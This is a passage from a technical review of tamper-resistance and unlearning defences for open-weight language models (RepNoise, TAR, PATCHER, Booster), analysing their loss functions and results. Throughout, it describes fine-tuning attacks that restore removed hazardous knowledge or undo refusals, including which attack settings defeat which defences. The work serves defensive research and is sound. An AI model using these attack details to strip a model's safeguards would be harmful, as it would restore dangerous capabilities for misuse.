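With β at 0.1, negative preference optimisation starts out about half as fast as gradient ascent and later becomes over a thousand times slower. It still doesn't stop, and Zhang and colleagues prove logarithmic growth only for logistic regression, so their proof does not guarantee slow growth in a deep network.

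In their experiments, the slower push was enough to avoid collapse. They judged forgetting on TOFU by whether a statistical test could distinguish the unlearned model from one that had never seen the authors to be forgotten. When they removed 10% of the authors, negative preference optimisation with a retain loss was the only method that passed this test while keeping most of the model's general ability. It could also pass with 50% removed when they raised the weight on the retain loss to 5, and with 90% removed when they raised it to 12.

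None of these tests included a fine-tuning attack, so they are evidence of stable unlearning but not of tamper resistance. Negative preference optimisation fixes the excessive push on wrong answers, but its push is still weak after a simulated attacker recovers the harmful capability. The weight *w* can't exceed 2, and it multiplies a gradient that is close to zero on tokens the model predicts confidently. At a token probability of 0.99, the push is at most 0.02, compared with 0.99 for inverse cross-entropy.

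Because *w* depends on the whole answer, a few very unlikely tokens can also stop the loss from lowering the probability of all the others. This could help explain why Yin and colleagues found models in which a few tokens became extremely unlikely while the average probability stayed fairly high.

### Taking the logarithm of the loss

Another way to restrain gradient ascent is to maximise the logarithm of cross-entropy, which divides the gradient by the current cross-entropy. When cross-entropy is 10, the gradient is a tenth as large. The resulting training loss has no minimum either, but in the single-answer example cross-entropy grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

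Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, use this in a defence called RepNoise. They explain that the loss-raising term "can be very large and dominate the loss function". RepNoise minimises a combination of three terms:

ordinary loss on harmless text + *a* · noise loss − *b* · log(average loss on harmful text)

The noise loss pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text towards random noise. The average in the last term is over the network's layers, with the output layer applied to each layer's activations. RepNoise trains on pairs of texts that contain the same question, one with a harmful answer and the other with a refusal. It masks the tokens that the two texts share, so the model isn't penalised for understanding the question.

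Dividing by an average loss scales down every token's contribution by the same factor, so a token that the model already gets wrong still receives a larger push than one it predicts well. It is also unclear how strong the term was, because the paper's main equation and its algorithm swap the symbols for the two weights. Depending on which is right, *b* was 0.001 or 1 in the main experiment.

The loss-raising term achieved little on its own in the experiments. Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b-chat by fine-tuning it on harmful answers, then scored its replies with a classifier that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. They ran a weak attack with 1,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.00003, and a strong attack with 10,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.00008.

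| Defence | Before attack | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary training | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Gradient ascent slowed the weak attack but had no effect on the strong one. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an earlier paper that shares several authors with RepNoise, found a similar limit. It combined a loss-raising term with ordinary training, but attacks with learning rates above 0.00008 still produced harmful behaviour.

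Rosati and colleagues trace the difference to where in the network the changes occur. Gradient ascent with ordinary training mostly changed the last layers, where it lowered the probability of harmful tokens. A simple classifier could detect harmful content from the activations as easily as in the original model. RepNoise spread its changes through the network, and freezing the first ten layers during defensive training removed the protection. Bounding or slowing the loss-raising term may therefore keep training stable without extending the defence to earlier layers.

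According to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), SEAM, introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Model*, also uses a logarithmic loss and minimises −log(cross-entropy) on harmful answers. This loss is again secondary, because SEAM's main protection comes from a separate term that makes harmful fine-tuning damage general ability.

RepNoise's protection depends heavily on the attacker using data similar to the defender's. In the experiment above, the defender trained on the same examples as the attacker. Protection held when the attacker used unseen examples from the same dataset, but it failed on HEX-PHI, a different set of harmful questions. When Tamirisa and colleagues ran their own fine-tuning attacks on a RepNoise model, 74.5% of harmful requests then succeeded, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary refusal-trained Llama-3 model, though RepNoise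 was built on the older Llama-2.

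## Maximising entropy along the simulated attack

TAR keeps the two loops of MLAC, and the attacker still minimises cross-entropy, but the defender maximises the entropy of the attacked model's predictions on harmful text, so *T* is negative entropy. With this defence, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average biosecurity score after attack was half the undefended model's, but its general ability fell by 12.6 points. Maximising entropy without simulated attacks gave almost no protection.

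### The training procedure

The initial safeguard, which Tamirisa and colleagues call random mapping, gives each token in the vocabulary its own fixed random vectors. The defender then trains the model so that, on harmful text, its activations at each token line up with that token's vectors in every layer. With *h* for the activations and *r* for the random vectors, the loss is

1 − |cos(*h*, *r*)| on harmful text + cross-entropy on ordinary text

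where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This lowers the score of the released model before anyone tampers with it.

For biosecurity, TAR picks each simulated attack from six types, which combine three kinds of data with two learning rates, 0.00002 and 0.00004. Two of the kinds of data are biology texts from different sources. In the third, the attacker trains on ordinary text for about two thirds of the attack on average, then switches to harmful text.

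An attacker can stop at any point, so the defender wants protection against attacks of every length. Running separate attacks of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps would take 544 fine-tuning steps for each defensive update. TAR instead runs a single 64-step attack and treats its checkpoints as the ends of shorter attacks. These attacks are not independent, because the longer ones contain the shorter ones, but together they take only 64 steps. TAR scores every checkpoint on the same batch of harmful text, which reduces noise in the gradient. The simulated attacker does not train on this batch, which matters because Nichol and colleagues had found that first-order meta-learning works worse without such a separation.

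With *n* checkpoints θ₁ to θₙ, and *H*(θₖ) for the average entropy of the predictions at checkpoint *k*, the tamper-resistance loss is

*T* = −(1/*n*) Σₖ *H*(θₖ)

The retain loss is

*R* = cross-entropy on ordinary text + ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

where *h*(*x*) is the current model's activations on ordinary text and *h*₀(*x*) is those of a fixed reference model. The paper is inconsistent about this reference: its equation uses the model after random mapping, but its pseudocode uses the original model. The weight λ on *T* is 4 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and 3 for chemical security. At one attack per update, the 750 updates take 48,000 simulated fine-tuning steps.

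### The case for entropy

Entropy can't exceed log *V*, or 11.76 for Llama-3, at any checkpoint, so one extreme checkpoint can't make up for many bad ones. If the average over 16 checkpoints is 11.5, for example, no checkpoint can be below 7.6, because the other 15 contribute at most 11.76 each. This guarantee holds only near the top of the range, since an average of 11.03 would allow one checkpoint to have zero entropy. A bound alone doesn't prevent an early spike, though, as the run with clamped cross-entropy showed.

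The other argument is that a model at maximum entropy gives every token the same probability, so its cross-entropy is 11.76 on any text. The attacker's loss can't fall as long as entropy stays at its maximum.

In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) use the same loss for a different reason. They want the model to guess when given the forgotten text, as a randomly initialised network would. Henderson and colleagues' standard similarly compares the released model with a randomly initialised one. However, a trained network can match a random network's predictions and still be much quicker to fine-tune.

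Their experiments support the claim that the loss is stable. They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget what it knew about 20 real people, using a retain loss throughout. Its average score on five general tests fell from 56.6% to 52.9% with entropy maximisation, 39.1% with negative preference optimisation and 36.8% with gradient ascent. Entropy maximisation also had the highest forgetting score of the three. The experiments didn't include a fine-tuning attack, so they don't measure tamper resistance.

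### Weaknesses in the argument

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, give the gradient of entropy with respect to a logit:

∂*H*/∂*zᵢ* = *pᵢ*(−log *pᵢ* − *H*)

The quantity −log *pᵢ* measures how surprising token *i* would be, and *H* is the average surprise. Maximising entropy therefore lowers the logits of tokens that are less surprising than average and raises the rest, regardless of which token is correct. The gradient vanishes when the prediction is uniform, as it should, but also when the model is certain.

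The table shows the push on the correct token for Llama-3's vocabulary, assuming the other tokens share the remaining probability equally. The last column is for the divergence from uniform that SOPHON uses.

| Probability of the right token | Entropy | Cross-entropy | Push, negative cross-entropy | Push, negative entropy | Push, divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.999 |
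| 0.9 | 1.50 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.57 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10.91 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 11.758 | 6.91 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 1/128,256 | 11.762 | 11.762 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy loss has a very small gradient when a token's probability is 0.999, so it could fail to lower the probability of a token that the attacker has fully relearned. This gradient is still about 19 times as large as that of negative cross-entropy, and it is much larger at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5.

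Maximising entropy works less well on real predictions than the table suggests, because a language model usually puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.14 and the entropy, which is the average surprise, is 2. The token's surprise is 1.97, close to that average, so the push on it is only 0.005. Training then flattens the prediction mainly by lowering the probability of more likely tokens. If the model is confidently wrong, maximising entropy raises the right token's probability at first.

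High entropy also doesn't guarantee a high loss for the attacker. In the earlier table, a probability of 0.1 for the right token gives 93% of the maximum entropy but a cross-entropy of only 2.30. The argument that the attacker's loss can't fall is strictly true only at maximum entropy, and it weakens quickly below that.

A model can also make its predictions nearly uniform while keeping all its knowledge, which is entropy's counterpart to label flipping. Dividing the logits (5, 0, 0) from the earlier three-token example by 100 raises the entropy from 0.08 to 1.0983, just below the maximum of 1.0986, but leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. Always picking the top-ranked token therefore gives the same answers as before, and an attacker can recover the original probabilities by multiplying the logits by 100.

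Simulated attacks probably make this shortcut less effective. Fine-tuning can quickly scale the logits back up, which would lower the entropy at later checkpoints and push the defender's training towards other changes. Without simulated attacks, nothing in the loss discourages the shortcut.

### Two directions of divergence

Maximising entropy and SOPHON's divergence from uniform both aim for a uniform prediction, but they measure the distance to it in opposite directions. Writing *u* for the uniform distribution, the two are

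KL(*p*‖*u*) = Σᵢ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢV*) = log *V* − *H*

KL(*u*‖*p*) = −log *V* − (1/*V*) Σᵢ log *pᵢ*

The first line, which *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) also derives, means that minimising KL(*p*‖*u*) is the same as maximising entropy. The second line is SOPHON's loss. KL(*p*‖*u*) weights each token by the model's probability for it, so tokens with near-zero probability barely count, whereas KL(*u*‖*p*) weights all tokens equally, so each of those tokens adds a large penalty.

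*The Devil is in the Margin* (2021) shows that KL(*u*‖*p*) behaves like a linear penalty on the average gap between the highest logit and the others. If one of Llama-3's logits is 40 above all the rest, KL(*u*‖*p*) is about 28, and a gap of 80 raises it to about 68. KL(*p*‖*u*) is about 11.76 in both cases, and its gradient is almost zero.

KL(*u*‖*p*) has no upper bound, but the defender minimises it, and it can't go below zero. No checkpoint can therefore earn an unlimited reward, as one can with negative cross-entropy. A checkpoint where the attacker has fully recovered the capability instead adds a large penalty and a strong gradient, as a defender would want. However, KL(*u*‖*p*) pushes less strongly than entropy at moderate probabilities, such as 0.5 and 0.1 in the table. Tamirisa and colleagues did not report a version of TAR with KL(*u*‖*p*), so it is unclear which direction of KL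 would resist attacks better.

In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) describe a loss as entropy maximisation, but its formula is cross-entropy with a uniform target, which has the same gradient as KL(*u*‖*p*). They object that the gradients of such losses vanish near the uniform distribution, and instead use the squared difference between the highest logit and the average logit. The gradient of this replacement also reaches zero when all logits are equal, but it isn't divided by the vocabulary size, so near that point it is roughly 250,000 times as large as the cross-entropy gradient for Llama-3. They did not test the replacement against relearning.

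### How uniform the predictions should be

Other unlearning researchers question whether a defender should aim for maximum entropy. *BLADE* argues that the usual loss keeps adjusting tokens whose predictions are already close to uniform, which disturbs parts of the network that ordinary text also uses. It therefore stops training on a token once its entropy passes a chosen fraction of the maximum. The choice of fraction matters a great deal, because a cut-off at 90% of the maximum would still let the correct token have a probability of about 13%.

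Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, agree that entropy is a better target than negative cross-entropy, because lowering the right token's probability may just shift it to a synonym. But they argue that a few likely tokens determine what a model writes, so flattening probabilities across the whole vocabulary is mostly wasted. Their method flattens them only among the most likely tokens, and only at the start of each sensitive phrase. On a TOFU test with Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.71 for forgetting, compared with 0.002 for Entesari and colleagues' method, which covers the whole vocabulary. Entesari and colleagues had found their own method among the best, so the ranking seems to depend on the set-up.

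*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) proposes a more natural target than a uniform guess: the entropy a model shows when asked about invented facts it could never have learned. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) recommends lowering entropy on the text to forget, so that repeated sampling can't turn up the forgotten answer by chance. This makes sense against an attacker who can only ask questions, but one who has the weights can retrain the model, and a confident harmless answer doesn't by itself prevent that.

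### Results on Llama-3-8B

Tamirisa and colleagues compared TAR with four methods that do not simulate attacks. Earlier sections described two of them, Min Posterior and LLMU. Max Entropy maximises entropy on harmful text. RMU, from the paper that introduced WMDP, alters the model's internal activations on harmful text. Each cell gives percentage scores for biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, in that order. Guessing scores 25%.

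| Defence | General ability before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3, 68.2, 68.2 | 70.5, 47.8, 46.4 | 70.5, 47.8, 46.4 |
| Max Entropy | 65.0, 67.5, 66.5 | 33.2, 50.0, 28.7 | 65.8, 45.7, 41.7 |
| Min Posterior | 65.6, 66.8, 66.6 | 50.4, 49.5, 41.8 | 66.0, 47.5, 41.9 |
| LLMU | 65.5, 67.0, 66.1 | 29.9, 30.1, 27.6 | 61.3, 44.3, 41.3 |
| RMU | 65.8, 67.6, 66.8 | 31.2, 27.5, 29.5 | 64.9, 46.0, 42.2 |
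| TAR | 54.7, 56.5, 60.7 | 28.1, 28.4, 23.6 | 35.2, 27.1, 28.6 |

After the attacks, the TAR model's advantage over guessing was 78% smaller than the undefended model's in biosecurity, 91% smaller in chemical security and 83% smaller in cybersecurity. The other methods mostly suppressed the knowledge at first, but the attacks restored most of it. TAR lowered general ability by 7.5 to 12.6 points, compared with at most 2.3 points for the others.

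The scores after attack are averages over 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects, so they can hide failures of the defence. If four biosecurity attacks had restored all the knowledge and the other 22 had restored none, the average would have been 34.6%. The real results were somewhat similar, in that TAR stayed near chance against most attacks but was less reliable when the attacker trained small added matrices or used some learning rates outside the simulated range.

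Of the 26 biosecurity attacks, 20 also fine-tune only on biology text from a collection that TAR had trained on, and they vary the optimiser, learning rate, batch size or method. Two use harmful text from a source TAR had not trained on, two mix harmful and ordinary text, and two use only ordinary text. Every attack lasts 500 steps, about eight times as long as the simulated attacks.

### What each part contributes

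Max Entropy and TAR use the same loss on harmful text, but after attack, biosecurity scores were 65.8% for Max Entropy and 35.2% for TAR. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simulating attacks, because TAR also uses random mapping and gives up more general ability. Versions of TAR with parts removed allow a closer comparison.

| Version | General ability before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
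|---|---|---|---|
| Random mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both, λ = 1 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| Both, λ = 4 | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The version with simulated attacks only is the closest comparison to Max Entropy. Neither uses random mapping, and their general ability differs by 2.5 points, but their scores after attack differ by 30. They also differ in the activation penalty and training settings, but these are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The resistance comes mainly from applying the loss at attacked weights.

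Max Entropy's chemistry result is a further sign that the loss is not enough. The model scored 50.0% before any attack, slightly above the undefended model's 47.8%. Training may have flattened the model's predictions without changing their ranking, as in the example with scaled logits. Training on passages of chemistry text may also have had little effect on how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

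Simulated attacks don't help with every kind of unlearning. When Sondej and colleagues tried to remove cruel tendencies from a model, adding simulated attacks made no difference, while switching to a cross-entropy loss had the largest effect. They suggest that such tendencies may be shallower than knowledge and skills.

Random mapping barely changes TAR's score after attack, which is 35.5% without it and 35.2% with it. It matters because, without it, the released model scores 47.3% on biosecurity questions before any attack. The average attack then lowers the score, so an attacker would do better to use the released model unmodified. This happens because *T* is computed only on attacked weights. A fair measure of a defence is therefore the higher of the scores before and after attack.

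Raising λ from 1 to 4 lowered the score after attack by 4.7 points and general ability by 7.8. The paper describes the gain in resistance as nearly 10%, which its own figures don't support. Most of the protection was already present at λ = 1, where the model had lost only 4.8 points of general ability compared with the undefended one. A developer who wants people to use the model might well prefer λ = 1.

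The choice of simulated attacks mattered more than this change in λ. After similar attacks had broken earlier versions, Tamirisa and colleagues added the attack that switches from ordinary to harmful text. This lowered the average score after attack from 44.9% to 35.2%, and the score reached by attacks of that type from 58.7% to 29.7%. TAR can be patched against a known weakness, but the size of the improvement shows how much its resistance depends on the defender anticipating the attack.

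### Longer attacks and longer inner loops

In the 1,000-step attack mentioned earlier, the attacker's cross-entropy stopped falling after about 200 steps and never dropped below 7. Entropy stayed close to its maximum of 11.76 for roughly those 200 steps, more than three times the length of the simulated attacks. The loss remained high after the predictions were no longer nearly uniform, so maximum entropy can't fully explain the later resistance. When Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack with the training data in different orders, the results varied more after step 500 (discussed in a later section).

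A cross-entropy of 7 is extremely high for a language model that has just trained on similar text. It means the right token typically gets a probability of about 0.0009, and a model that predicted tokens only from their overall frequency might do about as well. The attacked model had apparently failed to relearn the ordinary English in the biology passages, let alone the hazardous facts. TAR seems to work by disrupting all learning from this kind of text, not just the learning of dangerous knowledge.

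Longer inner loops kept the attacker's loss high for longer. When Tamirisa and colleagues compared lengths of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, the loss also levelled off at a higher value as the length grew. If the number of updates stays at 750, the total number of simulated steps rises from 6,000 at a length of 8 to 48,000 at a length of 64. Defenders can therefore increase resistance by using more computing power, at least up to a length of 64 steps.

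### Fine-tuning for harmless purposes

To see whether people could still adapt a protected model, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two TAR models on economics texts and tested them on school-level economics questions.

| Model | Economics before | Economics after | WMDP before | WMDP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 59.7% | 64.7% | 28.1% | 30.1% |
| Chemical security | 58.6% | 62.8% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

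Both models improved at economics and recovered little or no hazardous knowledge. The test was mild, since economics has little in common with either subject and the learning rate was a tenth of the lowest rate in the simulated attacks. It also lacked an undefended model for comparison, so we can't tell whether TAR slowed the learning.

Harmless work closer to the restricted subject could be much harder. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR keeps the hazardous score low after an attack, general ability is also low, whereas in preliminary tests general ability often stayed high with the other defences. They warn that ordinary users would have to keep harmful-domain text out of their training data or risk a poor model. A biology teacher or medical researcher might find that difficult, because the biosecurity version trains against general cell biology as a stand-in for dangerous material.

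## Losses that reward safe answers or slow the attacker's progress

Instead of seeking a high harmful loss, a defender can score the attacked model's safe answers, so that the defence succeeds if the model still refuses after harmful fine-tuning. Another option is to make each harmful training step achieve less, whatever the initial harmful loss.

Only Tamirisa and colleagues offered such a loss as a remedy for negative cross-entropy. They named its two faults and chose a preference loss for the version of TAR that protects refusals. The other methods have different aims: PATCHER makes long simulated attacks practical, Booster slows the decrease in harmful loss, and SEAM makes harmful training ruin the model. PATCHER and Booster also avoid negative cross-entropy, while SEAM avoids it only in part.

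### Preferring refusals on the attacked model

A refusal safeguard trains the model not to share harmful knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place. The refusal version of TAR therefore uses harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The simulated attacker trains on the harmful answers, and at checkpoints during this training the defender computes the DPO loss, which compares the refusal with the harmful answer.

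Let *p* be the probability that the attacked model gives to a whole answer, and *p*₀ the probability from a fixed reference model. The loss depends on a margin *m*, which measures how far the model has shifted towards the refusal:

*m* = β [log(*p*(refusal)/*p*₀(refusal)) − log(*p*(harmful)/*p*₀(harmful))]

*T* = log(1 + exp(−*m*))

The constant β is 0.1 in TAR's official training recipe, according to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*.

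Suppose the reference model gives the refusal a log-probability of −20 and the harmful answer −60, and an attack moves them to −50 and −30. The refusal's log-probability has fallen by 30 and the harmful answer's has risen by 30, so *m* is −6 and the loss is 6.00. If the same attack on a defended model leaves them at −25 and −70, *m* is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47.

This is the ordinary two-class cross-entropy from earlier, with refusal as the correct label. The defender minimises it, and it can't fall below zero. Its slope is almost 1 where the attacker has succeeded (0.998 at a margin of −6) and falls to 0.007 at a margin of 5, which is the opposite of how negative cross-entropy behaves.

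The DPO loss also gives little reward for an early spike in the margin, because a huge margin at one checkpoint can only bring that checkpoint's loss to zero and can't offset the losses at the others. If the margins at four checkpoints are 50, −5, −5 and −5, the average loss is 3.76, compared with 0.47 for a margin of 0.5 at all four.

The loss does not constrain how likely either answer is on its own. In the example, the defended model's refusal also became less likely, but the harmful answer's likelihood fell more. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that the loss "does not necessarily encourage a flat adversary loss", although a flat loss was their goal for hazardous knowledge. The attacker's loss can fall steadily as long as the refusal stays ahead of the harmful answer.

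They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way for 100 outer steps, with λ at 0.1, on conversations from Anthropic's dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. They then ran five fine-tuning attacks and counted how many HarmBench requests succeeded. The comparison includes R2D2, which trains against adversarial prompts, and Representation Rerouting, which disrupts the model's activations on harmful text.

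| Defence | MT-Bench before attack | Harmful requests that succeed after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 72.5% |
| R2D2 | 6.0 | 78.3% |
| RepNoise | 6.2 | 74.5% |
| Representation Rerouting | 8.0 | 84.8% |
| TAR with DPO | 6.3 | 63.9% |

TAR has the lowest rate, but it is only 8.6 points below ordinary refusal training, and nearly two thirds of harmful requests still succeed. The paper's running text gives the rate as 61.7%. TAR also lowered the MT-Bench score by 1.8 points on a ten-point scale. R2D2 and RepNoise started from different models, so their scores are not directly comparable.

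TAR did much better on hazardous knowledge than on refusal, but the DPO loss may not explain the difference. The refusal version was trained for less than a seventh as many outer steps, and its tamper-resistance loss had a fortieth of the weight used for biosecurity. A model under attack also has less to relearn when it still has the knowledge and has only been trained to refuse. Tamirisa and colleagues did not report a refusal version trained with negative cross-entropy, so the experiment can't show how much DPO improved on that loss.

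### Storing one long attack and reusing it

PATCHER, a defence from June 2026, applies TAR's first-order approximation directly by storing the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the current model on harmful answers for 300 steps.
2. Subtract the current weights from the copy's weights. The difference, δ, is the attack vector.
3. Take 1,000 defensive steps on refusals, using the same δ throughout.
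4. Start again from the new weights, for 15 rounds in all.

If *C* is the cross-entropy on refusals to harmful requests, the defender minimises

α · *C*(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · *C*(θ)

with α at 0.5. The first term trains the model to refuse after the attack, and the second trains the released model to refuse. Both are ordinary losses that can't go below zero, and neither uses a harmful answer.

Reusing each attack for many defensive steps makes long attacks practical. Fifteen rounds need 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 defensive steps, whereas running a new 300-step attack before every defensive step would need 4.5 million. In the paper's tests, training took 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for plain training on the same refusals. Running the attack and defence in parallel reduced the 2.25 hours to 1.55.

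#### What the two propositions establish

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning* supports this design with two bounds on the relative error of the defender's gradient. The relative error is the distance between the gradient the defender uses and the exact gradient, divided by the length of the exact gradient.

The first result compares simulated and real attacks of different lengths. Part of the bound is the error from ignoring second derivatives, which simulating more steps cannot remove. The rest grows with the number of extra steps in the real attack. A longer simulation therefore tightens the bound until it is as long as the real attack.

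The second result is that reusing an old attack vector adds an error proportional to the length of the attack and the number of defensive steps since the defender computed the vector. This term contains the square of the learning rate, so for small learning rates it should matter less than the error from ignoring second derivatives.

The size of this difference depends on the loss. The ratio of the reuse error to the main term of the other error is the learning rate times the number of reuses times *M*, where *M* is an upper limit on how sharply the refusal loss can curve. With PATCHER's learning rate of 0.00001 and 1,000 reuses, the ratio is *M*/100, so reuse adds only about 1% to the error if *M* is 1 but doubles it if *M* is 100. Both results also assume plain gradient descent and the same training data for the simulated and real attacks. PATCHER uses AdamW, a version of Adam, and its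 real attackers train on different data.

The experiments suggest that 1,000 reuses was too many. The share of answers that were harmful on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 8.8% with 200 reuses to 11.0% with 500 and 18.2% with 1,000.

#### Results and the choice of judge

The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model. The attacker updated all the model's weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers, mixed with 800 school maths problems. A larger model, Qwen3-Max, scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on three sets of requests, averaged over five runs.

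| Defence | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on refusals | 56.0 | 38.8 | 58.6 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |

PATCHER also helped larger models. On AdvBench, it lowered the share of harmful answers from 56.2% to 33.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 90.7% to 56.4% for Llama-3-8B. It helped much less when the attacker used Toxic-DPO, a different harmful dataset. In that case, 71.4% of the small Qwen model's AdvBench answers were harmful, compared with 76.1% after plain training.

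The size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. With four other judge models, the share of harmful answers on AdvBench was between 19.5% and 31.1% for plain training and between 14.0% and 21.9% for PATCHER. PATCHER still came first with each of them, but it reduced harmful answers by only 28% to 30%, compared with 67% with Qwen3-Max as the judge. The gaps of 5.5 to 9.2 points are only slightly larger than the standard deviation of PATCHER's own scores.

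A small human check favours Qwen3-Max. A student labelled 200 AdvBench answers and found 51 harmful. Qwen3-Max found 54, including 42 of the student's 51. The other judges were not checked this way, so it is hard to say which estimate is closer to the truth.

#### A higher harmful loss that no term requests

During simulated attacks, the PATCHER model had a higher loss on harmful answers than a model with plain refusal training, even though the training objective contains no harmful answers. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning* suggests that training the attacked model to refuse implicitly raises the loss on harmful answers.

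Rewarding refusals could raise the loss on harmful answers because all possible answers share a fixed total probability. If the attacked model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.99, all other first words share the remaining 0.01, so a harmful answer that begins differently has a loss of at least 4.6 on its first word. The harmful loss rises only as far as confidence in the refusal requires, and the gradient shrinks once the model refuses reliably.

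#### Instability without a harmful term

Raising α from 0.1 to 1 steadily reduced harmful answers after an attack. At α = 1, however, only the attacked model counts toward the loss, and training was sometimes so unstable that the released model produced incoherent text, even though the loss has a lower bound.

To see one way this can happen, suppose a model has a single weight θ, the refusal loss is (θ − 3)², and the attack always adds 2 to θ.

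| α | Best θ | Released model's loss | Attacked model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

At α = 1, the best defence is to release a perfect model minus the changes the attack will make, so that the attack restores the perfect model. PATCHER's measurements follow the same pattern. The attacked model's loss exceeds the released model's when α is small, roughly equals it at 0.5, and falls far below it for larger values. A real network has many weights, so training may find values that keep both losses low, but only if the objective includes both.

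### Penalising the progress of a harmful step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, look at how quickly the harmful loss falls. They had noticed that fine-tuning on harmful data lowers this loss sharply, while fine-tuning on harmless film reviews slightly raises it. Their method simulates one harmful step and penalises the drop it produces. Writing *f* for the loss on refusals, *h* for the loss on harmful answers and *g* for the gradient of *h*, the defender minimises

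*f*(θ) + λ [*h*(θ) − *h*(θ − α*g*/‖*g*‖)]

Dividing *g* by its length ‖*g*‖ fixes the length of the simulated step at α.

For a small step, the change in a loss is approximately the gradient times the step. The step here is −α*g*/‖*g*‖, and *g* · *g* is ‖*g*‖², so

*h*(θ) − *h*(θ − α*g*/‖*g*‖) ≈ α *g* · *g*/‖*g*‖ = α‖*g*‖

Booster's penalty is therefore close to a penalty on the size of the harmful loss's gradient. The defender looks for weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat, whether that loss is high or low.

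For a model with two weights, (3, 4), and a harmful loss equal to half the sum of their squares, the loss is 12.5 and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. A simulated step of length 0.1 moves the weights to (2.94, 3.92), where the loss is 12.005. The loss therefore drops by 0.495, close to the approximation of 0.1 × 5, or 0.5.

Booster updates the weights using the harmful gradient before the simulated step minus the harmful gradient after it. In the example, this difference is (0.06, 0.08). With λ at 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty moves the weights to (2.97, 3.96), where the same simulated step would lower the loss by only 0.490.

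That update also lowers the harmful loss, from 12.5 to 12.25, because a bowl-shaped loss is flattest at its lowest point. Huang and colleagues observed something similar in their real model. Its harmful loss started below that of a model with plain refusal training but fell slowly during the attack, and after 2,000 steps it was the higher of the two. A low starting loss would count as failure under negative cross-entropy, yet this model gave far fewer harmful answers.

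Like TAR, Booster omits the term with second derivatives, but this affects Booster much less. The difference between two nearby gradients already reflects the curvature of the harmful loss, and for small α it approximates the gradient of α‖*g*‖. The omitted term is smaller by another factor of α.

#### Results in a fine-tuning service

Booster is meant for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. The attacker can add harmful examples to the data but can't access the weights. In the default test, a customer uploads 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, and the company fine-tunes Llama-2-7B by training small added matrices. A classifier then evaluates the model's answers to 1,000 harmful requests.

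Booster reduced the share of harmful answers from 33.7% to 8.3% without lowering accuracy on the customer's task of classifying film reviews. When 20% of the data was harmful, 25.5% of answers were harmful, compared with 61.7% after plain refusal training. The defender needed only 50 harmful examples for the simulated steps, though 20 were too few. Each update takes three gradient calculations, and training took a little over three times as long as usual.

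The results depend heavily on the settings. Raising λ from 20 to 100 increased the share of harmful answers from 5.2% to 77.2%, and raising the simulated step length from 0.1 to 0.5 increased it from 8.3% to 72.4%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a large λ outweighs the refusal loss, and that a long step makes training unstable and no longer resembles a real attack.

Another possible cause is the formula's last term, −λ*h*(θ − α*g*/‖*g*‖), which is negative cross-entropy on a model one step into an attack and has no lower bound. The first harmful term normally limits its effect, because the two gradients nearly cancel when the step is short. They cancel less as the step gets longer, so Booster may then have some of the instability it otherwise avoids.

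### Adding shifts to the activations

A hybrid defence from September 2026 combines Booster with Vaccine, which perturbs activations instead of weights. While the model trains on refusals, Vaccine shifts the output of each attention layer in the direction that raises the refusal loss fastest. This trains the model to keep refusing when its activations are disturbed, as they could be by harmful fine-tuning.

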